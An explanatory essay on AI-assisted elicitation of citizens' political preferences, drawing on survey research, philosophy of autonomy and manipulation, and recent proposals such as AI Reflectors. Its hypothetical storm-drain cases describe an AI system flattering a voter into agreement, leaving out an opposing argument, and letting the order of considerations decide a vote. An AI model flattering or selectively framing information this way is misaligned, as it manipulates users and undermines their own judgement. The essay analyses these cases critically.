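# Using AI dialogue to help citizens work out what they want, without steering them

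## What people know about their own political wants

Governments and researchers ask citizens what they want through elections, referendums, opinion polls and public consultations. Any procedure that gets a person to state a preference, meaning a ranking of one option above another, is a form of elicitation. In the 2020s several groups of researchers proposed a new form, in which a conversation with an AI system helps a person work out a view before stating it. The case for this rests on a much older finding that people often lack settled preferences for polls and ballots to record.

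Suppose a voter finds a measure on her ballot that she has never heard of, which would let the county borrow $200 million to rebuild its storm drains and repay the loan out of property tax. She may have no view on whether yes or no is better because she has never thought about storm drains, in which case her preference is unformed. Or she may have wants that conflict, such as a street that stays dry and a tax bill that doesn't rise. Her preferences are then contradictory, and thinking more about either one won't resolve the conflict. She will probably vote on the measure in both cases, and nobody counting the votes can tell which case she was in.

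### Answers that change between interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a panel of American voters who answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse had no comparable panel of politicians, but he estimated from congressional voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have repeated their position.

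Over three interviews, people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse could think of only two explanations that fitted. Either some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense, or the public contained one group with fixed opinions and another whose answers were random. The second explanation, the "black and white" model, fitted the data almost perfectly on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted somewhat worse on other questions, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

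Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question twice. Thirty hold a fixed view, and the other 70 toss a coin each time. All 30 repeat their answer and so, by chance, do about half of the 70, which makes about 65 people who answer consistently. A survey in which 65% of people answer consistently is therefore compatible with 70% having no view on the question. Political scientists call the answers of that 70% non-attitudes.

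Converse found that different controversies attract different groups of people, which he called issue publics. Someone with firm opinions on racial policy might have hardly a thought about foreign aid, or the reverse. None of the eight issue publics he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, on government and private enterprise, included less than 20 per cent. So a voter who knows nothing about drains may still have a view on schools.

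George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for non-attitudes more directly, by asking Americans whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about a magazine story that retold the experiment. Across a series of surveys on fictitious or little-known laws, the share ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, according to HuffPost's *Beware* (2013). When Bishop's group explicitly offered the reply "haven't thought much about this issue", the share with an opinion on the act dropped in one experiment from 24 to 4 per cent. Most people who would otherwise have given an opinion evidently had no attachment to it. Bishop's group concluded that respondents felt pressure to answer and made up an opinion on the spot from the wording of the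 question.

HuffPost and the pollster YouGov repeated the experiment online in 2013, with "unsure" as an option, and 15 per cent gave an opinion. They then told other respondents that either President Obama or the Republicans in Congress wanted the fictitious act repealed, which was enough to divide opinion by party. When Obama was the supposed supporter, 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed with repeal, against 3 per cent of Democrats. When it was the Republicans in Congress, 28 per cent of Democrats disagreed, against 4 per cent of Republicans.

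### Considerations on both sides

Converse's respondents seemed to answer at random, and HuffPost's followed a cue. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer an explanation for both kinds of behaviour that doesn't assume people have no thoughts on the issue. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration". They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that people answer a question by averaging the ones on their minds at that moment. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but those the person has thought about recently are more likely to.

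Suppose, in an example adapted from theirs, that four-fifths of a woman's considerations about public spending favour more of it. If she answers from a single consideration drawn at random, she will say "more" 80 per cent of the time, and her answers in two interviews will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. That is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty, even though she clearly leans towards more spending. If she draws three considerations and goes with the majority, agreement rises to about 81 per cent. The account also reproduces Converse's odd result over three interviews, because she draws afresh from the same considerations each time, so an old answer predicts her next one as well as a recent answer does.

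Zaller and Feldman looked for the considerations behind people's answers in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, and conducted 360 interviews in a second round a month later. The questions concerned government job guarantees, the level of government services and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main phrases in each question before answering it. Over the two rounds, 36 to 48 per cent of the first group showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with roughly three-quarters of the second group.

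One respondent in Zaller and Feldman's study, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government services in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Neither interview showed any sign of conflict. Such reversals were common. People whose remarks across both interviews all favoured the same side repeated their answer 73 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 63 per cent for people whose remarks split evenly. But the consistency of people's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether their answers would change. People can contradict themselves from one month to the next without feeling torn, so asking voters whether they feel conflicted may not reveal the contradiction.

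A minute's reflection did not clearly make people's answers more stable either. When pooled, Zaller and Feldman's figures show that 74 to 82 per cent of people who talked before answering gave the same answer in June, compared with 79 to 87 per cent of those who answered straight away. The gap may mean nothing, because the second set of figures covers far fewer people. Still, if stopping to think were enough to settle a view, we would expect those who talked first to be more consistent.

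### Choosing one thing and pricing another higher

All of this could be a problem of memory: people forget half of what they believe and answer from the rest. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found rankings that flipped even when every relevant fact was on the page in front of the person. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

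- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94, which is almost the same. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

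Carelessness does not explain the reversals, because it would have produced errors in both directions, and 144 of the students never made the opposite reversal. Indifference does not explain them either, because the students rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and the ratings were just as high on pairs where they reversed. The money in this experiment was imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested fourteen students individually for real winnings. Each student went through the bets three times, and before the final, binding round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider. Even so, in about 56 per cent of the cases where a student chose the safe bet, he asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in about 11 per cent of the cases where a student chose the long shot. Fourteen people is a very small sample, but Lichtenstein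 and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Their explanation is that people start from different places in the two tasks. To name a price, a person starts with the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so the odds weigh more. The effect was weaker when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for a buying price instead of a selling price, which fits this explanation because buyers tend to name lower prices.

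Psychologists call a preference of this sort constructed, meaning that the person puts it together while answering, and the form of the question affects the result. The idea needs some care when applied to politics, because a voter may have decades of experience with taxes and floods, whereas a student has no history with a bet made up of four numbers. But the students had two preferences, rather than none or a weak one, and it isn't clear that either was the real one. The same could happen to a voter, who might choose new drains over a new library and yet accept a larger tax rise for the library.

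### The measurement-error reply

Other political scientists have long thought this picture too bleak. If citizens had no meaningful views, Christopher Achen wrote in 1975, "democratic theory loses its starting point". He argued that vague survey questions could produce all the instability Converse had seen. He treated each answer as a true attitude plus a random error caused by the clumsiness of the question. If the attitudes never change and the errors are independent, the correlation between answers in two interviews equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from the attitudes. A correlation of 0.4 could then occur even if citizens' attitudes were perfectly stable, because the questions were bad. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged answers to several questions on the same broad subject, so that the errors would partly cancel, and found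 that stable opinions were widespread.

Zaller and Feldman objected that "error" here is mostly a name for whatever is unexplained. Freeder, Lenz and Turney later made the more damaging point, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, that averaging cancels randomness from any source, including the person answering. To test whether the noise came from the questions or from people's opinions, they used surveys that had asked people to place the candidates or parties, as well as themselves, on each issue.

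Their leading case is an American panel of 475 people who answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the answers raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61 for all four. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who had correctly placed the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who had done so on none. Both groups' answers to the same questions were averaged, so vague wording alone should have lowered both correlations about equally. A defender of Achen could say that people who follow politics also find the questions less vague, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. Freeder and his co-authors replicated the analysis in other American and British panels and concluded that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

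Stable opinions are also weaker evidence that people know what they want than they seem. Freeder and colleagues found stability mainly among people who knew their party's position and agreed with it, but took no position on whether the opinion or the party loyalty came first. Some of these people will have chosen a party that matched their opinion, while others will have adopted the opinion from their party, much as HuffPost's respondents did with the imaginary act.

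The measurement-error school does seem right that many people have a steady general leaning that answers to single questions reflect poorly. Zaller and Feldman's account predicts the same thing, as the woman with four-fifths of her considerations on one side illustrates. But this doesn't help our voter much. She is voting on one measure, so she can't submit an average of her answers to four related questions, and a real leaning towards lower public spending may not tell her what to do about drains. The measurement-error argument is even less help in explaining preference reversals, where nothing in the questions was vague.

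### From the poll to the conversation

If people partly construct their preferences as they answer, the conditions under which they answer matter a good deal. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to improve those conditions. Organisers poll a random sample of the population. Participants then study balanced materials on the issue, discuss it in small groups, and answer the poll again. Fishkin presents the final result as what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the matter. It is therefore a hypothetical opinion that most of the public has never held, and participants still choose among options that the organisers wrote. The before-and-after design could also be used to evaluate an AI conversation.

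Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, treat AI dialogue as a further step in a series of methods for collecting people's opinions. The series starts with the ordinary poll, which collects quick opinions on fixed options, followed by the deliberative poll, which collects considered ones. The next tools let people write their own statements. On Pol.is, users submit short opinions and vote on one another's, and the software picks out statements with support across otherwise divided groups. In the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, participants write their views privately, an AI system drafts statements that the group might accept, and the participants comment on the winning draft before the system revises it.

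Revel and Pénigaud propose a two-step system they call "AI Reflectors". First, each person privately writes an answer to an open question, and the system prompts her to think about what she has written, offering arguments, testimony or contrary facts when they are useful or when she asks for them. The system then synthesizes everyone's considered answers, setting out where people agree and where their views cannot be reconciled.

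The proposed system would be a language model, which its developers train on very large amounts of text until it can write fluently and hold a conversation. Unlike a questionnaire, which can only record answers its authors foresaw, a language model can respond to whatever the voter types. If she mentions her flooded basement, for example, the model can ask how much extra tax she would pay for a dry one.

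The proposal sets two standards for a picture of public opinion. The first, which Revel and Pénigaud call the mirror criterion, is that citizens should recognise themselves in it. The second, the reflective criterion, is that they should have weighed what they want against other values, their own and other people's, before anyone records it. An ordinary poll is designed to meet only the first. On Zaller and Feldman's evidence, a poll may meet that standard fairly well and still be a picture of whatever was on people's minds that week.

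Revel and Pénigaud argue that even a good picture of what citizens want should not decide anything by itself, because there is no collective will waiting to be found. They borrow a standard example from voting theory. Four voters rank option A first, then B, then C. Two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If the most first places win, A wins with four of the seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B beats A by nine points to eight. The winner depends on the counting rule even though everyone's preferences are clear. Citizens can see a voting rule and object to it, but they cannot check in the same way that a language model gave each person's words equal weight, and the model cannot be held accountable for the outcome as an official can. Revel and Pénigaud add that people might stop contesting a verdict they believed came from a superior intelligence. They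 would let AI syntheses inform and put pressure on those who govern, and leave binding decisions to elections and accountable institutions.

Revel and Pénigaud are less convincing on the conversation itself. In their comparison of methods, they rate the ordinary poll as "heavy" in framing and AI Reflectors as having none. That seems wrong for a system that picks which testimony and which contrary facts a person hears. If Zaller and Feldman are correct, she will more easily recall whatever came up in the conversation when she decides on her answer, and a different selection might have led her to a different answer. This is the danger of steering, which is influence on her final view that comes from the system's choices rather than from her reasons or the relevant facts. Revel and Pénigaud recognise the risk in their discussion of future research, where they worry about false information, coercion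 and people who give in to an objection the AI has raised. They suggest laboratory experiments in which professional facilitators, who are trained to notice when one party is dominating a discussion, help judge how hard the AI is pushing.

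## Telling clarification from steering

To judge whether an AI system is pushing too hard, facilitators need to know what counts as too hard. If a voter starts with a settled view, they could check whether she still holds it afterwards and, if not, what she learned in between. But the voter facing the storm-drain measure may have started with no view to compare her answer with. Clarification means helping her reach a view based on relevant facts and on reasons she accepts as her own, but it is harder to say how anyone could tell that this has happened.

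Suppose four residents of her county each lean towards voting no on the $200 million loan, talk to an AI system, and then decide to vote yes.

- Ruth believed the loan would add $900 a year to her property tax. The system shows her the county's estimate, which is $90.
- Colin hears six considerations, three on each side, and the system happens to put the ones about flooding last. If it had put the ones about cost last, he would have stayed with no.
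- Petra hears that her questions are unusually thoughtful, and that people with her sense of community tend to look beyond their own tax bills.
- Hamid hears a sound argument that cleaning up after floods costs the county more than new drains would. The system leaves out an equally sound argument for waiting, which is that the county could apply for a state grant next year.

Most people would say that Ruth's conversation helped her and that something went wrong in Petra's. Colin's and Hamid's cases are harder to judge. A usable standard should at least distinguish Ruth's case from Petra's, and also explain what is troubling about the other two.

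### Keeping the starting view, or making it consistent

The simplest standard is fidelity, which requires that a conversation leave people with the view they brought to it. A system that meets this standard cannot steer anyone, and compliance is easy to check by asking people their view before and after. Fidelity is probably the right standard for a system that fills in a questionnaire on someone's behalf. But all four residents changed their minds, so all four conversations fail, including the one that corrected Ruth's mistake about her taxes. The problem is worse for someone with an unformed preference, because fidelity may preserve a nearly random answer, if Converse was right that many survey answers are close to coin tosses.

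Consistency looks more promising when a voter's wants conflict. The county can't act on all of them, and she may be glad to find that out before she votes. Suppose she wants a dry street, no rise in her taxes and no cuts to the library, and the county has no other source of money. She can have any two of these but not all three, so she can become consistent by accepting the tax, accepting the cuts or putting up with the floods. In general, someone with *n* wants that clash only when taken all together has at least *n* ways to become consistent, one for each want she could give up.

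Her choice may depend on what the system asks. "Would you let your neighbours' homes flood to save $90?" encourages her to give up the low tax bill, while "Should pensioners pay more so that your street stays dry?" encourages her to give up the drains. Either choice would leave her equally consistent. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, the philosopher John Christman (1991) made a more drastic version of this point against theories that equate autonomy, or self-government, with a well-integrated set of desires. He argued that brainwashers could give their victim perfectly coherent desires, and could make an entire life just as coherent. A system that aims for consistency therefore has a reason to point out a conflict, but no basis for telling the voter how to resolve it.

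### What a fully informed voter would want

Ruth's case suggests a different standard, the view a person would hold if she knew all the relevant facts. She said no because of a wrong number, and protecting that answer seems perverse. Something similar happens outside politics. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting those beliefs changes the preferences. The standard also explains the complaint about Hamid's conversation, since a fully informed Hamid would know about the grant.

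Colin reaches opposite conclusions depending on the order in which he hears the same six considerations, though he is equally well informed either way. A standard based on what people would want if fully informed may therefore give no single answer for someone like him.

The standard also lets someone other than the voter decide. Suppose a system could predict, almost without error, that a month's study would bring Ruth round to yes, and it submitted a yes on her behalf while she was still saying no. It would have met the standard even though Ruth hadn't made the decision. Christman objects to any test of autonomy based on reasons that are objectively good whatever the person thinks of them, because such a test no longer reflects the decisions of real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a similar difficulty in moral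 theory, where an idealised, more rational self can end up imposing obligations on the actual one. So the standard supports telling Ruth about the $90, but she must still decide what to make of it.

### Endorsement, and how the view arose

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to leave the judgement with the person. In 1971 he argued that what matters is whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, summarises his examples of three drug addicts. Only the unwilling addict is at odds with himself, because he wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. The willing addict is content with the desire and would try to regain it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no attitude to the desire.

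A voter can have the same kind of conflict with herself if she notices that she is voting no mainly to spite the council and wishes she weren't. A conversation might help her notice this. The corresponding standard is endorsement, which means that she accepts the stated view as her own after considering it. This standard is attractive for people who started with no view because it doesn't require an earlier preference or an expert's idea of what they should think.

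But Petra would gladly endorse her yes, because the system told her that thoughtful, public-spirited people choose yes, and she would like to be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on autonomy points out that manipulated people's judgements about their own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Requiring her to endorse her endorsement doesn't solve the problem, because that judgement may be tainted too, and so may any further one.

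Christman addresses this by looking at how the desire arose. In the passage Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, he requires that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. He also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect and that her reflection was minimally rational. Ruth would hardly object to learning her real tax bill. Petra probably would object if she saw how the compliments were influencing her, and Hamid would want to know why nobody had mentioned the grant.

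This seems closer to right, though a person can judge a process differently from its result. Someone might resent the neighbour who nagged her into reading the county's flood report and still be glad she read it. It would be odd to conclude from her resentment that her view of the drains is not her own. Accounts built on self-reflection also appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, as Christman concedes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. Zaller and Feldman's teacher, for example, reversed position on government services within a month and showed no sign of conflict.

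### Judging the conversation instead of the voter

Judging a conversation by the fairness of its process avoids these difficulties. A fair conversation covers both sides, is factually accurate and gives the voter room to answer. Courts and deliberative polls rely on similar standards, and an outsider can check a transcript against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarises the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy, under which persuaders must not appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. This is a sensible rule for politicians, but it is difficult to apply to a language model, which can argue either side of the drains question equally fluently and may not accept reasons in the relevant sense. The fairness of an AI system therefore has to depend on what it shows the voter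 and how its designers decided what to show.

Ruth's conversation was fair, while Petra's and Hamid's were not. Colin's also looks fair, since he heard three true considerations on each side, but their order decided his vote. A fair-looking transcript is therefore not enough to rule out steering. A rule can't forbid ordering, because something has to come last. The encyclopedia gives a medical example: a surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, and even a surgeon who gives both has to give one first. Whether this makes neutrality impossible is a question for later.

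Comparing Colin's conversation with others that would have been just as fair helps show whether the system steered him. If changing the order, wording or examples, without any loss of truth or relevance, would have changed his answer, then his yes depends on the system's choices, which is what steering means. This test works even if Colin had no preference at the start, because it compares possible outcomes with each other. Ruth would probably say yes after any fair conversation, since any fair conversation would include the tax figure.

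This doesn't mean Colin should go back to no. His considerations may be so finely balanced that no fair conversation would settle the matter, in which case he should be recorded as undecided. A system that requires a yes or a no from everyone will record preferences that some people don't have.

### Persuasion, manipulation and accidents

Much of the public worry about AI and voters concerns manipulation, which philosophers define in different ways. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. People who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers people reasons they can evaluate, and they usually know that someone is trying to persuade them.

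A common objection to requiring that manipulation be hidden is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are visible and still seem manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are failed attempts at hiding, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is hiding nothing. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) drops the secrecy requirement and defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. Under pressure, it is a choice against the person's own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone just to end the nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, it remains to be seen whether pressure always works this way.

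Noggle counts flattery among the everyday forms of manipulation, and it has led Petra to think her reasoning was better than it was. On Susser and colleagues' definition, whether she was manipulated depends on whether anyone intended it. The developers may have trained the model to please its users, so that it compliments everyone, without any thought of a vote on drains. Philosophers would disagree about whether that is manipulation, though Petra's vote is equally suspect whichever view is right. Some would say that manipulation needs no intention, some that software can manipulate only in a looser sense, and others that carelessness by the designers is enough.

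Hamid heard a true premise and a valid argument, which he was free to evaluate. If a canvasser for the yes campaign had made the same argument on his doorstep, Hamid would have had little to complain about, because everyone knows that canvassers give one side. But he was using a system that offered to help him make up his mind, so he could reasonably assume that it had also told him the main points against the loan, which it had not. On Noggle's account, the same sentences could be fair persuasion from the canvasser and manipulation from the system. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan's view, that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, leads to a similar conclusion.

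Colin's case involves no persuasion and apparently no manipulation. Nobody had chosen a position for him to reach, told him anything false or hidden anything. The system also did not depart from a mistake-free order of considerations, because there was none. The last three considerations arguably took up too much of his attention, and Noggle's work from the 1990s treated misdirected attention as a fault that a manipulator can cause, but the opposite order would have misdirected his attention just as much.

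The encyclopedia describes a man on a packed subway car who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. The story is about blame, and an accidental bump would be quite different in that respect, but the rival would still be late. In the same way, a system that presents the same considerations in the same order to a million voters may move thousands of them in one direction, even if nobody meant it to.

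Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation harms people, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted as they did. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. They have a point about the evidence, since a transcript full of flattery shows that a system behaved badly but not whether Petra would have voted yes without the compliments.

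### Telling people how they reached their view

One way to find out is the disclosure test, in which someone explains to the voter how the conversation produced her view and asks whether she still holds it. Robert Young suggested something similar in 1980. According to Christman, Young thought people are autonomous if, once they become aware of how their upbringing shaped their motives, they can either shed those motives or identify with them.

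The test gives plausible results for all four residents. Ruth still says yes, because the explanation only repeats the figure that convinced her. Petra may feel manipulated. Hamid asks to hear the missing argument, and Colin realises that he doesn't know what he thinks. But the explanation has to be specific. "An AI system influenced your answer" would be true of all four, and it might scare Ruth into giving up a well-founded view. Colin needs to hear that people who heard the costs last mostly voted no. Only someone who has tried both orders on many people could tell him that, and even they could not be sure whether the order affected Colin.

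Timing matters too. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often value something more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A clarifying conversation is supposed to help these same people. By the time Colin learns about the order, he may have a real attachment to the drains and some respectable reasons for it. It would then be hard to say whether he has thought the matter through or is defending a choice he has already made.

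The more serious objection is that endorsement can itself be manufactured. Christman argues against Young that if the conditioning was fierce enough, the victim will go on identifying with her desires even after she learns where they came from. In a milder version involving AI, someone who has talked to the same system every day for a year, and has come to think of it as wiser than she is, might be delighted to hear that her opinion came from it. Christman's extra requirement, that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect, is meant to exclude such cases, but the person herself cannot tell whether it has been met, so an outsider would have to judge.

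The test is therefore more informative when people fail it. If a voter drops her view after hearing an accurate and specific account of how she came to hold it, that is fairly good evidence that she was steered. If she keeps it, the view may be her own, or she may have been steered very thoroughly.

### Contentment with what is on offer

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with preferences that are suspect before any conversation begins. In the fable of the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have unconsciously altered what they want to suit the options they have.

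Suppose Nell lives on the lowest street in the county. Her house has flooded six times, and each time the county repaired the drains somewhere else. She says she doesn't mind the water and would rather the county spent its money on the library. Her view is stable and consistent, and she endorses it. An AI might record that view after a fair conversation with her. But if she stopped wanting a dry house because she had no hope of getting one, the county would be using a preference caused by its own neglect as a reason to keep neglecting her street.

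Elster thought that adaptation undermines autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but argues that it does so because the influence is necessarily covert. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because they are out of reach. If Colburn is right, the disclosure test should work well here, because an adaptive preference would not survive it. But Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Making peace with things one cannot change is often sensible, and Nell may have done so without noticing.

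A system that treats contentment as a symptom poses the opposite danger, because it could talk almost anyone out of almost any preference. Such a system would also be insulting. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) starts from the complaint that the concept of adaptive preferences disrespects the people it describes. Terlazzo responds by setting requirements for the options a person has, not for the one she prefers. For Nell, this suggests the system should make sure she knows that the measure would pay for drains on her street, which no earlier proposal did. If she still prefers the library, the system should accept her answer. This won't catch every adapted preference, since six floods may have left Nell unable to believe the offer, but it avoids replacing her judgement with the system's.

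### Conditions on how preferences change

The standards so far apply to a single conversation. Kanwal and Tran extend them to long-term use of an AI system and express most of them mathematically. Their paper is a theoretical sketch and reports no experiment. At each step *t*, the person has beliefs and a set of preferences, θₜ, layered from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. The system's actions and the way its designers set up the interaction affect the person's beliefs and preferences at the next step. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole sequence, subject to five conditions.

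- Inner coherence: the conflict between the layers, added up over all the steps, must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the expected error in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not grow from one step to the next.
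- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

The second condition is open to the objection about manufactured endorsement, because a system that has reshaped someone's final preferences has also reshaped the judge. The third is there partly to prevent this. It measures influence at each step as

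Δₜ = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the baseline]),

where E is the expected, or average, state and d is a measure of distance. Each Δₜ must stay under one limit and their sum under another.

How far the system has moved someone depends on the baseline. Say Ruth's support for the drains goes from −0.5 to +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. Compared with no conversation, the system has moved her by a full point, and her conversation may be the one of the four that steered most. Compared with a talk with a well-informed county official, who would have told her the same tax figure, it has not moved her at all. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open and say that it should depend on the context. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm, as Nell's may.

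The averaging can also hide influence. Suppose an undecided voter starts at 0 and would move to +0.4 if she heard the considerations in one order and to −0.4 if she heard them in the other. If the system picks the order at random, her expected position is 0, the same as it would have been without the conversation. The formula therefore gives an influence of zero, even though either conversation would move her. Measuring the distance separately for each version of the conversation would fix this.

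Hamid's conversation would meet the epistemic condition if only his beliefs about floods and budgets counted, because everything he learned about them was true. It would fail if his belief that he had heard both sides also counted. Kanwal and Tran leave such choices, and the limits themselves, to future work, and say that their list of conditions is not the only correct one.

Designers of a system for voters could keep their conditions but drop their goal of improving the user's well-being, which may suit a civic system less well. A system with that goal must estimate whether Ruth would be better off with the drains, and it would then have its own reason to prefer one of her answers.

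## Finding the gaps and contradictions that matter

Even a system with no stake in Ruth's answer has to work out what kind of help she needs. People say "I'm not sure" for different reasons, and a response that helps in one case may be useless in another. Someone who has never heard what a proposal costs needs that figure, but more figures probably won't help someone who has thought about it for a month and still feels torn.

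Consider Joan, whose town spends $100 million a year and raises all of it in local taxes. Social care for elderly and disabled residents takes $30 million, roads $20 million, libraries $10 million and everything else $40 million. The council is consulting residents on next year's budget. Joan wants $6 million more for social care, but she also wants no tax rise, no cuts elsewhere and no borrowing. At least five things could be unclear in the view of someone like her:

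- She lacks a fact. She may not know that $6 million comes to $150 for each of the town's 40,000 households, or she may think the town has money to spare.
- She has not compared two things she values. She would give up something for better care, but has never asked herself whether it would be road repairs or library hours.
- She wants things that the town cannot provide together.
- She is ambivalent. She knows the facts, has thought about care and libraries, and still finds that neither comes first.
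- She does not wish to hold a view, and would rather leave budgets to the councillors she voted for.

Joan certainly has the third problem. The town would need $36 million for care and $70 million for the rest, a total of $106 million, but taxes bring in $100 million. She may not feel any conflict, because each want is reasonable by itself and the shortfall only appears when the costs are added together.

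The other problems are harder to tell apart, and a system may have to try a remedy and see whether it works. If Joan's doubts vanish when she hears about the $150, she lacked a fact. If she answers easily the first time someone asks her about roads and libraries together, she hadn't compared them before. If neither helps, she may be ambivalent. To find out whether she wants a view at all, the system has to let her say she has no opinion, as Bishop's group let people say they hadn't thought about the fictitious act.

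### When a question is needed

Joan's view will always have more gaps than she has time to fill, and most of them don't matter. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) proposes a rule an AI agent can use to decide which ones do. If one option is acceptable however the person might fill the gap, the agent should act without asking. If there is always an acceptable option, but which one depends on how the person fills the gap, the agent should ask the question that decides between the options. If no option meets the person's requirements, learning more about their preferences won't help, and the agent should propose changing one of the requirements.

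In symbols, let P be what Joan has said so far, and Comp(P) the set of all complete rankings of the options that fit it. For a ranking p, let Γ(p, C) be the set of acceptable options under the constraints C, such as the budget limit. The options that are acceptable however she completes her ranking are

R = ⋂ Γ(p, C), taken over every p in Comp(P).

- Act if R contains at least one option.
- Ask if R is empty but Γ(p, C) contains something for every p.
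- Relax if Γ(p, C) is empty because no option meets the constraints. Among the permitted changes δ that would make some option acceptable, propose one with the lowest cost(δ).

Li and colleagues also use the first two steps when the goal is uncertain, such as when a group hasn't agreed whether to please most people or to protect whoever does worst.

Here is a case where the gap makes no difference. Suppose Joan has accepted that someone must pay, and the council offers three ways to fund the extra care: a tax rise, a cut to roads or a cut to libraries. She would rather pay the tax than see either cut, but has no idea which cut would be worse. Two rankings fit what she has said:

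1. tax, roads, libraries
2. tax, libraries, roads

The tax rise comes first in both rankings, so R contains the tax rise and the system has nothing to ask. If she had put the tax rise last, one ranking would start with roads and the other with libraries. R would then be empty, so the system should ask her which cut she would mind less.

For a voter, "act" has to mean something weaker than it does for an agent that books meetings. The system should stop asking about that gap and let her record her own answer. An unnecessary question can do harm. If preferences are partly constructed, asking Joan to choose between roads and libraries may lead her to make up a preference she didn't need, which the council might later read as her considered view.

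### How well models follow the rule

Li and colleagues tested several language models on 4,320 tasks that involved assigning objects to people, scheduling meetings, choosing a shared apartment or pairing up the members of two groups. In one task, four residents rank four apartments, but one resident hasn't said whether he prefers the first or the third. The household has agreed to choose the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. Whichever he prefers, nobody ranks the first apartment last, and each of the others is somebody's last choice, so the model should choose the first apartment without asking him.

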